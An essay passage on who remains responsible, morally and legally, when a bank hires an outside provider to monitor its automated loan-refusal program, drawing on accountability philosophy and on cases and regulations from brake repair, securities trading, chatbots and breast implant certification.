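*Causing* a harm is a matter of fact, so no contract can transfer it. The bank's program refused the applicant, and this remains true after the bank hires a monitoring provider. At most, the provider becomes a second cause. Rubel and colleagues' account covers omissions as well as actions, so the provider's failure to flag a refusal can help explain the harm. But a mistake in a report cannot contribute to refusals that happened before it. If the program wrongly refuses 1,000 people a month, as in the earlier example, and the provider reports once a quarter, the program will have wrongly refused 3,000 people before the first report is due.

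The *task* of preventing harm is the easiest thing to hand over, which is the purpose of the monitoring contract. But the provider takes on only the monitoring, and somebody at the bank still has to choose the provider, send it complete data, read the alarms and correct the decisions. Some duties don't come from any particular job or contract. Rubel and colleagues point out that every adult has a duty to operate heavy machinery carefully. The duty to treat loan applicants fairly is probably similar, and the bank cannot escape it by hiring someone.

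*Blame* depends on what each party did, knew, and could reasonably have found out. The bank cannot hand over blame by agreement, but hiring a monitor can change these facts. It can reduce the bank's blame because it is a precaution, but it can also increase it, since a bank that receives quarterly reports on its refusals can no longer say that it had no way of knowing what they show.

Bovens gives the most useful definition of *answerability*, which he calls accountability, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. It is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not impose those consequences itself. An ombudsman, for instance, often cannot punish an agency but can expose its failures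 to a parliament that can put pressure on it. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition fits a bank equally well.

By this definition, much of what a monitor does has little to do with answerability. Blocking a refusal is control, which Bovens distinguishes from answerability because orders, incentives and rules can direct people's conduct without anyone having to explain it. Publishing an approval ratio is transparency, which gives a forum information but does not create a forum. The provider does give an account when it reports to the bank, but under the ordinary commercial contract described earlier, the provider is the actor and the bank is the forum. The bank can question the provider, judge its work and dismiss it. The provider has no such power over the bank, and the refused applicant has none over either.

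Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, gives a larger example of the same problem, citing research which found that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The Bank's defenders and critics are therefore arguing about different kinds of accountability. A lender could cause the same confusion if it advertised "full accountability" on the grounds that its monitor provider reports to the board every quarter.

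The provider could hardly answer to the applicant in the bank's place. It could explain how the monitor works and why it raised no alarm. But the bank chose the program, set the cut-off for approval and decided whether to allow appeals, so only the bank can give its reasons for those choices. The bank could pay the provider to write to applicants, but the provider would then be a spokesman passing on the bank's answer.

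*Liability* is the kind of responsibility that businesses routinely shift by contract. The bank can buy insurance, or have the provider promise to reimburse it for any damages. The applicant did not sign that promise, so she keeps whatever claim against the bank the law gives her. If the provider goes bankrupt, the bank has to pay without being able to recover the money.

Compensation is also a limited sum. If a wrongful refusal cost an applicant $10,000 and the provider pays her $4,000, the bank owes her at most $6,000. Blaming the provider, however, does not necessarily make the bank less to blame. Much of the appeal of the main argument for relieving the bank comes from assuming that it does.

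### The argument that the monitor relieves the bank

The argument runs as follows:

1. The bank took reasonable care by hiring a competent monitor.
2. The monitor provider was better placed than the bank to see the fault.
3. Whoever is better placed to see a fault, and has accepted the task of looking for it, is responsible if nobody notices it.
4. So the provider is responsible for the wrongful refusals, and the bank is not.

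The first premise may be true, but hiring a monitor is only part of taking care. Even a competent monitor misses some cases. The one in the earlier example catches 90% of wrongful refusals and misses 100 a month. A bank that has read the test results can foresee that about 100 people will suffer each month, even if it can't tell which ones. Reasonable care would presumably include doing something for them, such as offering an appeal to a person who will look at their original documents. A bank that offers no appeal has left out an obvious precaution, however good its monitor is.

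The second premise is true of some faults. The provider can compare thousands of decisions across groups, which no loan officer could do unaided. But the bank receives the complaints, knows when its lending policy changes, and hears from the developer about updates. It also prepares the nightly file, so it decides how much the provider can detect. Even when the provider sees a fault first, usually only the bank can reverse a loan refusal the fault caused.

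The provider may also depend on companies that the bank has never heard of. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe how companies now build software by connecting services that other companies run. Each company may understand only the nearby part of the chain, a limit that Cobbe et al. call the "accountability horizon". A single large cloud company may supply several parts of a chain, so the bank's loan program and its monitor could both depend on the same AI service without anyone at the bank realising. The chains also keep changing, so the second premise might be true when the bank signs the contract and false a year later, after one of the provider's suppliers changes its service.

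The third premise sounds reasonable, but it supports the conclusion only if the provider is *solely* responsible. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's warning that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal, each assassin is fully responsible for the death.

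The bank and the provider are more like two assassins whose victim would have survived a single bullet, because the harm occurs only if the bank makes a wrongful refusal and the provider's monitor misses it. Philosophers disagree about how responsible each assassin is, and Kiener explains that the answer depends on what it means to cause something. If it means transferring energy, each assassin contributes less than one whose bullet was enough to kill. If it means making a difference, each contributes more, because the victim would have lived if either had not fired. The second assassin's shot does not remove the first assassin's responsibility on either theory.

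The word "responsible" also changes meaning during the argument. The provider accepts a task and becomes answerable for how well it does that task. It does not follow that blame, answerability and liability for the refusals have all moved with it. A lifeguard has a better view of the pool than a toddler's father does, and has accepted the job of watching it. If the child gets into trouble while the lifeguard is asleep and the father is looking at his phone, the lifeguard's failure does not excuse the father.

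Still, handing over a task can end the duty to do it oneself. If the provider has properly taken on the nightly comparison of decisions, a loan officer who does not repeat it has not neglected a duty. Otherwise there would be little point in hiring the provider. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that the bank is not to blame for missing something it had good reason to leave to the provider. How much this helps the bank depends on how the monitoring failed.

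### When the monitor warned the bank

Suppose the monitor works, and in March the provider reports an approval ratio of 0.75. The bank files the report away and changes nothing until a newspaper publishes the story in September. The first premise of the argument is then false, because taking care includes acting on warnings. The bank deserves more blame than it would have without a monitor, since it knew of the pattern for six months. The provider did what it agreed to do, and deserves little or no blame unless it had a right to tell the regulator and kept quiet.

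The case is less clear if the warning concerned one refusal and was among the 2,880 alarms in a month, more than two thirds of them false. A tired reviewer who dismisses a real alarm under those conditions has a fair excuse. The bank has a weaker excuse, because it decided how many reviewers to employ and how many alarms each had to read.

### When the monitor failed silently

Now suppose an update in February changes the format of the nightly file, and the monitor stops reading the refusals for one type of loan. Its display still shows no problems, so for months the bank assumes there are none.

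This is the bank's strongest case, but it depends on whether the bank ever tested the monitor. If the bank had regularly planted wrongful refusals in the file, it would probably have discovered the fault within weeks. Without such tests, it could not tell whether the monitor had found no problems or had stopped checking for them. A bank that ran the tests, but whose monitor failed between two of them, deserves little or no blame.

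Kiener argues that even a blameless party may have to answer for a harm. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. In Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. The driver meets both conditions.

The argument for this starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a father had good reason to take his children to the beach today but could not, he now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver had every reason not to hit the child. If he called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the family. The next best thing he can do is acknowledge his part, explain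 what happened and assure them that he took care. Evidence that he took care protects him from blame, but he still owes them the explanation, even if they already know the facts.

Not everyone accepts this. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and concludes that the driver is not answerable for the accident. Kiener describes his own argument as an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive proof. Lechterman reports a similar disagreement over accountability. On one prominent view, nobody can be accountable for something they are not responsible for. Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote an influential paper on computers and accountability in 1996, thought people could be, for instance when their subordinate, pet or machine caused the harm.

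The case for answerability seems stronger for the bank than for the driver. The driver had no reason to expect an accident that day, but the bank knows its process will wrongly refuse some people every month. Its decisions to choose that program and accept its error rate reflect its judgement. Someone who agrees with Shoemaker about the driver could still hold the bank answerable for those decisions, even if not for each wrong refusal.

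*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which take too many small steps for a person to usefully review each one. Under its proposal, the person in charge sets the agent's rules and limits beforehand and decides when it must hand a matter back. Afterwards, the person inspects the records and revises the rules. That person is answerable for harm regardless of fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The bank had such an opportunity when it chose the program, the provider and the alarm threshold, and again whenever it could have tested the monitor.

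Baum and colleagues also sort failures by where they occur, such as in the specified rules, in the system's compliance with them, or in the later inspection. This helps decide what each party has to explain. After the silent failure, the provider should explain why its monitor could stop reading data without raising an alarm, and the bank should explain how it checked that the monitor was running.

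### When the bank wanted a weak monitor

In a third case, the bank can choose between two monitors, one that catches 90% of wrongful refusals and one that catches 40%. It chooses the weaker monitor because that one will produce fewer embarrassing alarms. It then advertises that an independent company monitors its lending, and tells applicants who complain that the monitor found no problem.

Rubel and colleagues call this kind of conduct agency laundering, by comparison with criminals who mix illegal cash with a legitimate business's takings. In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it herself, but does not want a quarrel with the people who teach it. She therefore gives the decision to a committee of colleagues who she knows want the subject gone, and tells everyone who complains that the committee decided. Adapted to the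 bank, their definition has five conditions:

- The bank is morally responsible for its lending.
- It brings in a monitor, which becomes part of the explanation for what happens to applicants.
- It presents the monitor as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job.
- This obscures how much the bank's own choices contributed to the result.
- As a result, the bank fails to give an adequate account of the refusals.

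The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Rubel and colleagues imagine a second head of department who also wants the subject gone and knows that any full committee will probably agree, but appoints one because she believes in democratic decisions. She has to account only for appointing the committee, and can do so truthfully. Similarly, a bank that can afford only the 40% monitor isn't laundering responsibility if it says so publicly and explains its refusals itself, even if its contract with the provider is identical to the dishonest bank's.

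A bank can also launder its responsibility by influencing a result and then presenting it as an outside fact. Rubel and colleagues describe how Uber's app predicted high fares at busy times and prompted drivers to work. The extra drivers helped bring fares down, but Uber's chief executive said the market set the price. A bank does much the same if it persuades its provider to lower the alarm threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 and then announces that independent monitoring found nothing wrong.

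Laundering is a separate wrong from the refusals. Rubel and colleagues say an organisation can launder its agency even if it has met its other duties. So even if every refusal were correct, the bank would still have misled applicants about who was checking and how well. The provider may be innocent if it described its 40% monitor honestly, but it shares the blame if it knowingly lets the bank use its name in misleading advertisements.

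The bank can avoid laundering by giving its own reasons. Rubel and colleagues give the example of a court decision that let judges consider a program's risk score only if independent factors also supported the sentence. Similarly, a bank could tell an applicant which facts led to the refusal and how to dispute them, instead of telling her that the monitor raised no alarm.

### Nobody, too many people or the wrong person

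In every version so far, the bank has remained at least answerable, but a well-known argument suggests that for some machines nobody is responsible at all. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and have a real choice. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying in the manual how the machine will behave. If a candle burns normally and sets its owner's house on fire, the owner is responsible, even if he was using it properly. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not expected to explode.

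A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so its manufacturer cannot describe its exact behavior in the manual. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator chose it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

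In a footnote to his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers the "trivial solution" of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He rejects this because the program is for places that have no expert. If every machine could have one, he says, "nobody would need the machine in the first place." An automatic monitor avoids this objection because it can check every decision at little expense. But it cannot assume responsibility as the expert could, and if it also learns during use, Matthias's argument applies to it as well.

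For the bank, however, a working monitor narrows the gap. Matthias's argument depends on people being unable to predict or control what the machine does. Once the provider reports a ratio of 0.75, the bank can predict the next quarter's results fairly well, and it can stop using the program. Its excuse is therefore weaker after the first report than before it. The argument is also weaker from the beginning if the developer froze the program at launch, so that it no longer learns.

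Rubel and colleagues leave open whether genuine responsibility gaps exist, but warn that claiming one can be a way of laundering agency. Matthias also imagined a robot pet that teaches itself to gallop and injures a child. Rubel and colleagues add that the manufacturer may have sold the robot without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. If the manufacturer blames the unpredictability of machine learning, it diverts attention from its own decision to sell the robot. A bank that blames the unpredictability of its loan program likewise diverts attention from its decision to keep using it.

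There may also be more than one responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). A monitor could help with active responsibility by showing the bank's managers what they need to fix, but it does nothing for public accountability if its reports stay confidential.

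Kiener thinks the trouble with AI is an abundance of responsibility. Engineers, testers, managers and users all contribute to a harm and have some duty to guard against it, so they are all answerable, and so is the monitor provider. Nobody has the means to question all these people, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. After the bank adds a monitor, more people may owe a refused applicant an explanation, and she may find it harder to get one.

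Kiener allows that people who are more responsible may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. In lending, this suggests approaching the bank first. That choice is not arbitrary, because the bank took the application, made the decision and can reverse it.

Political scientists and computer ethicists call the practical side of this the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson described it for public officials in 1980, and Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems in 1996. When many people contribute to a result, an outsider may be unable to establish who did what. Bovens adds that officials often leave before their decisions take effect or turn out badly, so an organisation's conduct results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Three years after a refusal, the manager who chose the bank's monitor may well have left.

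Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top to account, hold every member responsible, or judge each individual by their contribution. The last is the fairest way to assign blame, but it requires evidence that outsiders rarely have. Treating the organisation as one actor is easier for an applicant, who then does not need to know which employee set the cut-off. But Cobbe and colleagues object that focusing on single organisations no longer fits systems that several companies run together. With a third-party monitor, at least three companies are involved, and each can blame the others.

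The bank could deal with this by borrowing from Bovens's second method. A minister answers to parliament for everything the ministry does, and then demands explanations from the officials below. The bank could likewise answer to the applicant for the whole process, including the monitor, and then question the provider and the developer under its contracts. The provider's reports to the bank would then be more useful to the applicant, because the bank would need them to answer her.

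Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator nearest to the accident may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's concern about misplaced blame differs from Matthias's concern that there may be nobody who could rightly be blamed.

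Adding a monitor means more people can be blamed when something goes wrong, such as the reviewer who dismissed a real alarm or the analyst at the provider who was on duty when the data stopped arriving. The provider as a whole could be blamed in the same way if the bank controls the provider's data, can end its contract and ignores its advice. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can protect itself better than an employee can and the provider agreed to the terms. But if a provider accepts responsibility for results it has no power to change, the bank may be paying it mainly to take the blame.

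### What the bank can fairly claim

Dividing the work is still acceptable, because no bank could do everything itself and specialists usually do their own part better. If hiring a good monitor never counted in a bank's favour, banks would have less reason to hire one.

Suppose a bank chose its program carefully, hired a competent provider that it could not easily influence, sent complete data, tested the monitor, acted on the alarms and offered appeals. If a wrongful refusal still gets through, the bank deserves little or no blame, and it can tell the applicant so. Kiener says that when everyone knows a person was not at fault, a short explanation may satisfy the duty to answer. The bank can do more than the lorry driver, because it can usually reconsider the loan.

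The bank may still owe the applicant compensation. People who accidentally break a neighbour's window normally expect to pay for it, even if they were careful. The bank has a stronger reason to pay, because it profits from automated lending and knows that some refusals will be wrong, while the applicant had no say in how it decides. One objection is that the bank should not bear the whole cost of an accident that was nobody's fault. Matthias notes that society often spreads such costs through taxes and insurance. Insurance would suit the bank well enough, since it knows roughly how many errors to expect and can include the premium in the price of its loans.

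A bank that has to pay for its errors even when it has been careful still has a financial reason to be careful. If each wrongful refusal cost $500 to put right, a bank with no monitor would owe $500,000 a month for its 1,000 errors. If a monitor caught 90% of them and reviewers corrected those before anyone suffered a loss, the bank would owe $50,000. Even after paying for the monitor and 720 hours of review, it would probably save a good deal. The saving depends on applicants claiming what the bank owes them. If the people it wrongly refuses never find out, the bank still owes them the money but pays nothing, with or without a monitor.

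## What the law says when a monitored system does harm

Whether the bank has to pay for a wrongful refusal depends on which law the applicant sues under. In a negligence claim, she has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, and the bank can cite its monitor as evidence that it took care. A monitor helps the bank much less under laws that penalise the decision itself, however careful the bank was, or that hold a business liable for the carelessness of those it hires. Courts have decided very little about outside monitors of AI systems, so the closest authorities concern car brakes, share orders, ice cream and breast implants.

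### The driver and her mechanic

In December 1962 a Californian driver, Mrs. Rath, turned into a lane behind another car and pressed the brake pedal, but her brakes did not work. Her car hit the one in front and injured the woman in it. A garage had overhauled Rath's brakes about three months earlier, and had inspected and repaired the car after another collision two weeks before the accident. But the garage had fitted a hydraulic hose badly, and the hose rubbed against a wheel until it burst. A mechanic could have seen the damage, but Rath could not, and she had no warning that the brakes would fail.

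The injured woman's claim reached the California Supreme Court in *Maloney v. Rath* (1968). State law required cars to have working brakes, and a driver who broke that rule was presumed negligent unless she proved otherwise. Rath did so by showing that she had done what a careful owner would do. The court also declined to make drivers strictly liable, that is, liable even if nobody was careless, because many accidents have several causes and it would be unclear who was strictly liable to whom. It still held Rath liable because her duty to maintain the brakes was non-delegable, which meant she could hire a garage to do the work but had to answer for the garage's negligence.

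The court mainly wanted injured people to be able to claim compensation from whoever carried on the activity that hurt them, and it thought the rule would make it more likely that some defendant could pay. The rule did not excuse the garage. Rath had a right to recover the money from it, as Berman (1969) points out in *Torts*, a law review note on the decision.

A bank that hired a competent provider and could not have spotted the monitor's fault is in much the same position as Rath. Under the same rule, it would have to pay for the provider's negligence even if it proved that it had chosen the provider carefully. But a court might well decline to apply the rule to a bank.

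Somebody must have been negligent for the owner to be liable. If the hose had burst despite proper work by the garage, Rath would have owed nothing. A monitor that catches 90% of wrongful refusals may be as good as any on the market, in which case the 100 it misses each month do not show that its provider was careless. Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. In *Clark v. Dziabas*, another brake case, the California court required the owner to prove that no contractor's negligence had caused the failure. A later decision, *Dutcher v. Weber* (reproduced on Justia), noted that this was a heavier burden than owners had faced before. A bank with that burden would need the provider's test records, and would be wise to secure a right to them in the contract.

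A business is normally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, because it does not control how the contractor works. Non-delegable duties are exceptions to this rule, and Berman sorts them into three groups: the business chose or supervised the contractor badly, a statute or other source gives it a particular duty to the public, or the work is especially dangerous. The court relied on both statute and danger. Berman thought neither fitted well, since repairing brakes needs no special precautions and an ordinary driver has no special relationship with the public. On this reading, the court was mainly using drivers' insurance to spread the cost of accidents.

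The court drew on two rules in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, and lending fits them even less well than brakes do. The first rule covers precautions that a statute requires for other people's safety, and the second covers activities that threaten serious injury or death. Someone refused a loan may lose a house, but the refusal rarely injures anybody. In Meyer v. Holley (2003), the US Supreme Court also declined to read a non-delegable duty into the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in home loans as well as in sales. That case was about whether the owner of a real estate company was personally liable for a salesman's discrimination, and the Court applied the ordinary rules on when people are liable for the acts of those who work for them.

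However, a refused applicant may not need the doctrine. In Rath's case only the garage was at fault, whereas the bank itself refused the loan, using a program it chose. If a statute forbids lenders to discriminate, a lender that discriminates has broken it, whether or not the provider should have noticed. The provider's negligence may explain why the bank carried on for so long, and may give the bank a claim against the provider, but the bank is still responsible for the refusal.

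### Rules that keep the firm in control

Financial regulators have dealt with outsourced checking more directly. The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, requires a stockbroker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that reject orders that exceed a credit limit or look like mistakes. These controls are blocking monitors, and *§ 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires them to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

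The one exception is that a broker may let a customer that is itself a registered broker run some of the legal compliance checks, if the customer is closer to the investor behind the orders and can therefore check them better. The first broker must investigate thoroughly beforehand and have a written contract, and it cannot hand over the limits on financial risk. It also keeps all its obligations. The SEC thus allows a better-placed firm to do the checking without transferring responsibility to it, whereas the bank's argument for being relieved by its monitor assumed that responsibility belongs to whoever is best placed to see a fault.

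Brokers may also use an outside supplier's software. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of the regulator's staff and is not binding, explains the conditions. The broker must investigate the software itself rather than just take the supplier's word, even if the supplier is a regulated exchange. The broker must also be the only one able to adjust the controls during trading. *Market Access Rule*, part of a 2026 report by FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, criticises firms that did not understand how a supplier's controls worked or that let an exchange set their limits.

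Under this rule, an independent monitor could not serve as the required safeguard, however good it was, because the broker would not control it. The SEC's staff ask for independence only from the customer whose orders the software checks. Under a similar rule for lending, the bank would have to set its own alarm threshold and be able to defend it, while an independent company could run a second check with its own threshold. That seems sensible, since a bank can hardly answer for a control that it cannot change.

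European law reaches a similar result in broader terms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, governs how banks and other financial firms manage digital risks. Its Article 28, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), provides that firms using outside digital services "at all times, remain fully responsible" for their duties under DORA and financial services law. DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022). It would presumably cover a monitor that an outside company runs as an online service. But supervisors enforce the duties in Article 28, and other laws determine whether a refused applicant receives compensation.

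The EU's AI Act gives deployers their own monitoring duties, which are set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor how the system runs, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may pose a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use of the system. A bank could hire a third party to help with these duties but would remain responsible for them.

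Under Article 26, a financial institution fulfils its monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. It is not entirely clear whether this also fulfils the duty to suspend a risky system, which appears in the same subparagraph.

Article 26 does not bind banks yet. It was due to cover credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed this to 2 December 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI systems embedded in products that EU safety law regulates.

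The European Union's Digital Omnibus also removes an obstacle to monitoring by letting deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This processing is optional and subject to safeguards. A bank that has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity would at least have a legal way to give its monitor the data it needs.

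Duties to stop a system are rarer than duties to watch one. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the US, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Perez also studied 1,213 incidents of harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where somebody could have stopped a system that was doing economic harm, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, not technical. Two language models coded the incidents and may have made some of the same errors. The finding still fits the case of the bank, where staff could probably switch off the loan program in a minute if the bank had decided who was allowed to.

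### Blaming the machine

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused him a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

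Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from any of its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity", a phrase that news reports often attribute to the airline. The tribunal answered that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for all the information there.

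The decision carries limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court, and Air Canada offered so little evidence that a better prepared defendant might have done better. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal had to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline might win on that point by presenting regular outside testing as evidence of its own care, rather than by blaming the chatbot.

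Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar view of AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people, and compared an agent to a tool that does what somebody tells it to do. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story" and that it was not the time for new laws. His remarks show what the FTC may look for when it enforces existing consumer protection law, but they do not bind courts. Zweifel-Keegan therefore goes too far in concluding from the remark about audit trails that companies now face a de facto federal standard for keeping detailed logs. The comparison with a tool leaves out the harder case, in which an agent does something nobody told it to do.

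In California civil cases, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, began as a bill called AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It was a precaution, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that it knew of no defendant who had won with this argument. The committee also noted that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case.

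Business groups feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable and whether other parties were at fault, but the final text expressly allows it. In a Californian court, neither the bank nor the monitor provider can argue in its defense that its program acted autonomously. The bank can still argue that the provider was careless. Whether the provider's carelessness reduces what the bank owes depends on the law under which the applicant sues.

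The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives manufacturers less room to blame other companies, though it applies more narrowly. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. Suppose defective software in a self-driving car causes it to injure a pedestrian, and another company's monitor should have stopped the car but did not. The manufacturer owes the pedestrian full compensation and can then try to recover part of it from the monitor's provider under national law. If the monitor was also defective software, its provider may be liable to the pedestrian as a manufacturer too.

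The directive will not help a refused loan applicant. It covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but discrimination or purely financial loss is not enough for a claim. It is also aimed at makers and suppliers of products, so the bank would not normally be a defendant merely for using one.

### When alarms count against the bank

Liability often depends on what a defendant knew or could have found out, and an alarm is a dated record of both. This mattered for the trading firm Knight Capital after it lost more than $460 million in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that when Knight updated the software that sent its orders to the stock market, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still had an old, defective function. On 1 August, the function began sending orders repeatedly because it could not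 detect that they had already been filled. It turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 warning e-mails that named the order software and described an error as "Power Peg disabled", referring to the old function. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Once trading began, senior staff could see a large position building up on the firm's main risk monitor, but the monitor could not stop orders, sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits it was supposed to help enforce, and fell behind in busy periods.

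Knight had not designed the e-mails as alarms, and its staff generally did not read such messages. The SEC still described them as an opportunity to find and fix the fault. This should worry a bank whose monitor raises 2,880 alarms a month, since an investigator who already knows which refusal was wrongful can easily pick out the alarm that mattered. The SEC charged Knight with breaking the market access rule, mainly because its controls and procedures were inadequate, and did not treat the unread e-mails as a violation in themselves. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. It settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning.

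Company directors also have duties about warnings. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Court of Chancery said in the Caremark case (1996) that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Later decisions made clear that directors who have such a system can be liable for consciously ignoring its reports. These claims are hard to win because the plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just poor judgement.

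In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sued its directors and managers after an outbreak of the bacterium listeria killed three people. According to the complaint, managers knew that tests had repeatedly found listeria in the company's plants, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. The defence pointed out that the company had followed food safety regulations and undergone inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim against the directors proceed, because compliance and inspections did not mean that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

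A bank's directors would be in a fairly strong position if they received the provider's reports every quarter and acted on them. If they read that the approval ratio was 0.75 and did nothing, they would be more exposed to a lawsuit than if the monitor had been less informative. Refused applicants would gain little from such a lawsuit in either case, because the directors owe their duty to the bank, shareholders usually sue on its behalf, and any damages go to it.

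Going without a monitor may not protect the bank from liability, even though the legal teams that Liz O'Sullivan described thought they were better off without one. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a US appeals court considered two tugs that were towing coal barges up the east coast in March 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews in time to shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one company on the route supplied radios as a rule. The court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

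The radio sets were cheap and reliable, and would probably have saved the barges. There is little evidence about how well outside AI monitors for loans work, so the same case is harder to make for them. But comparing approval rates between groups takes only a few lines of code, and a bank that had never done it would struggle to explain why. A bank can therefore be negligent for having no monitor, and can be in a worse position if it has one and ignores it. It can avoid both risks by having a monitor, reading the alarms and correcting the problems they reveal.

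### When the checker is liable too

TÜV Rheinland is a German company that certifies products and manufacturers. European law required a certifier like this to approve the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. After the fraud came to light in 2010, PIP became insolvent, and patients sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued it in Germany for €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times in about ten years, always by appointment, and had not inspected its business records. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

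In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left national law to decide when a patient could claim damages. A checker's duties can therefore grow with what it learns, much as the bank's do. A monitor provider that sees refusals for one type of loan suddenly vanish from the nightly file should probably stop reporting that all is well.

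National courts then ruled differently on the same certifier. Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. An important fact in the French litigation was that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, which a check of its purchases against its output would have shown.

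The loan monitor's provider faces less risk of liability than TÜV Rheinland did, because the implant patients had suffered physical harm. American law is similar. Under the Restatement of Torts, a business that carelessly performs a service to protect third parties may be liable to them, for example where it took over a duty that its client owed them, but only for physical harm. The provider of a monitor for self-driving cars therefore faces a real risk of liability. A refused borrower who lost only money would need another basis for suing the loan monitor's provider, and she could hardly claim to have relied on a monitor she had never heard of.

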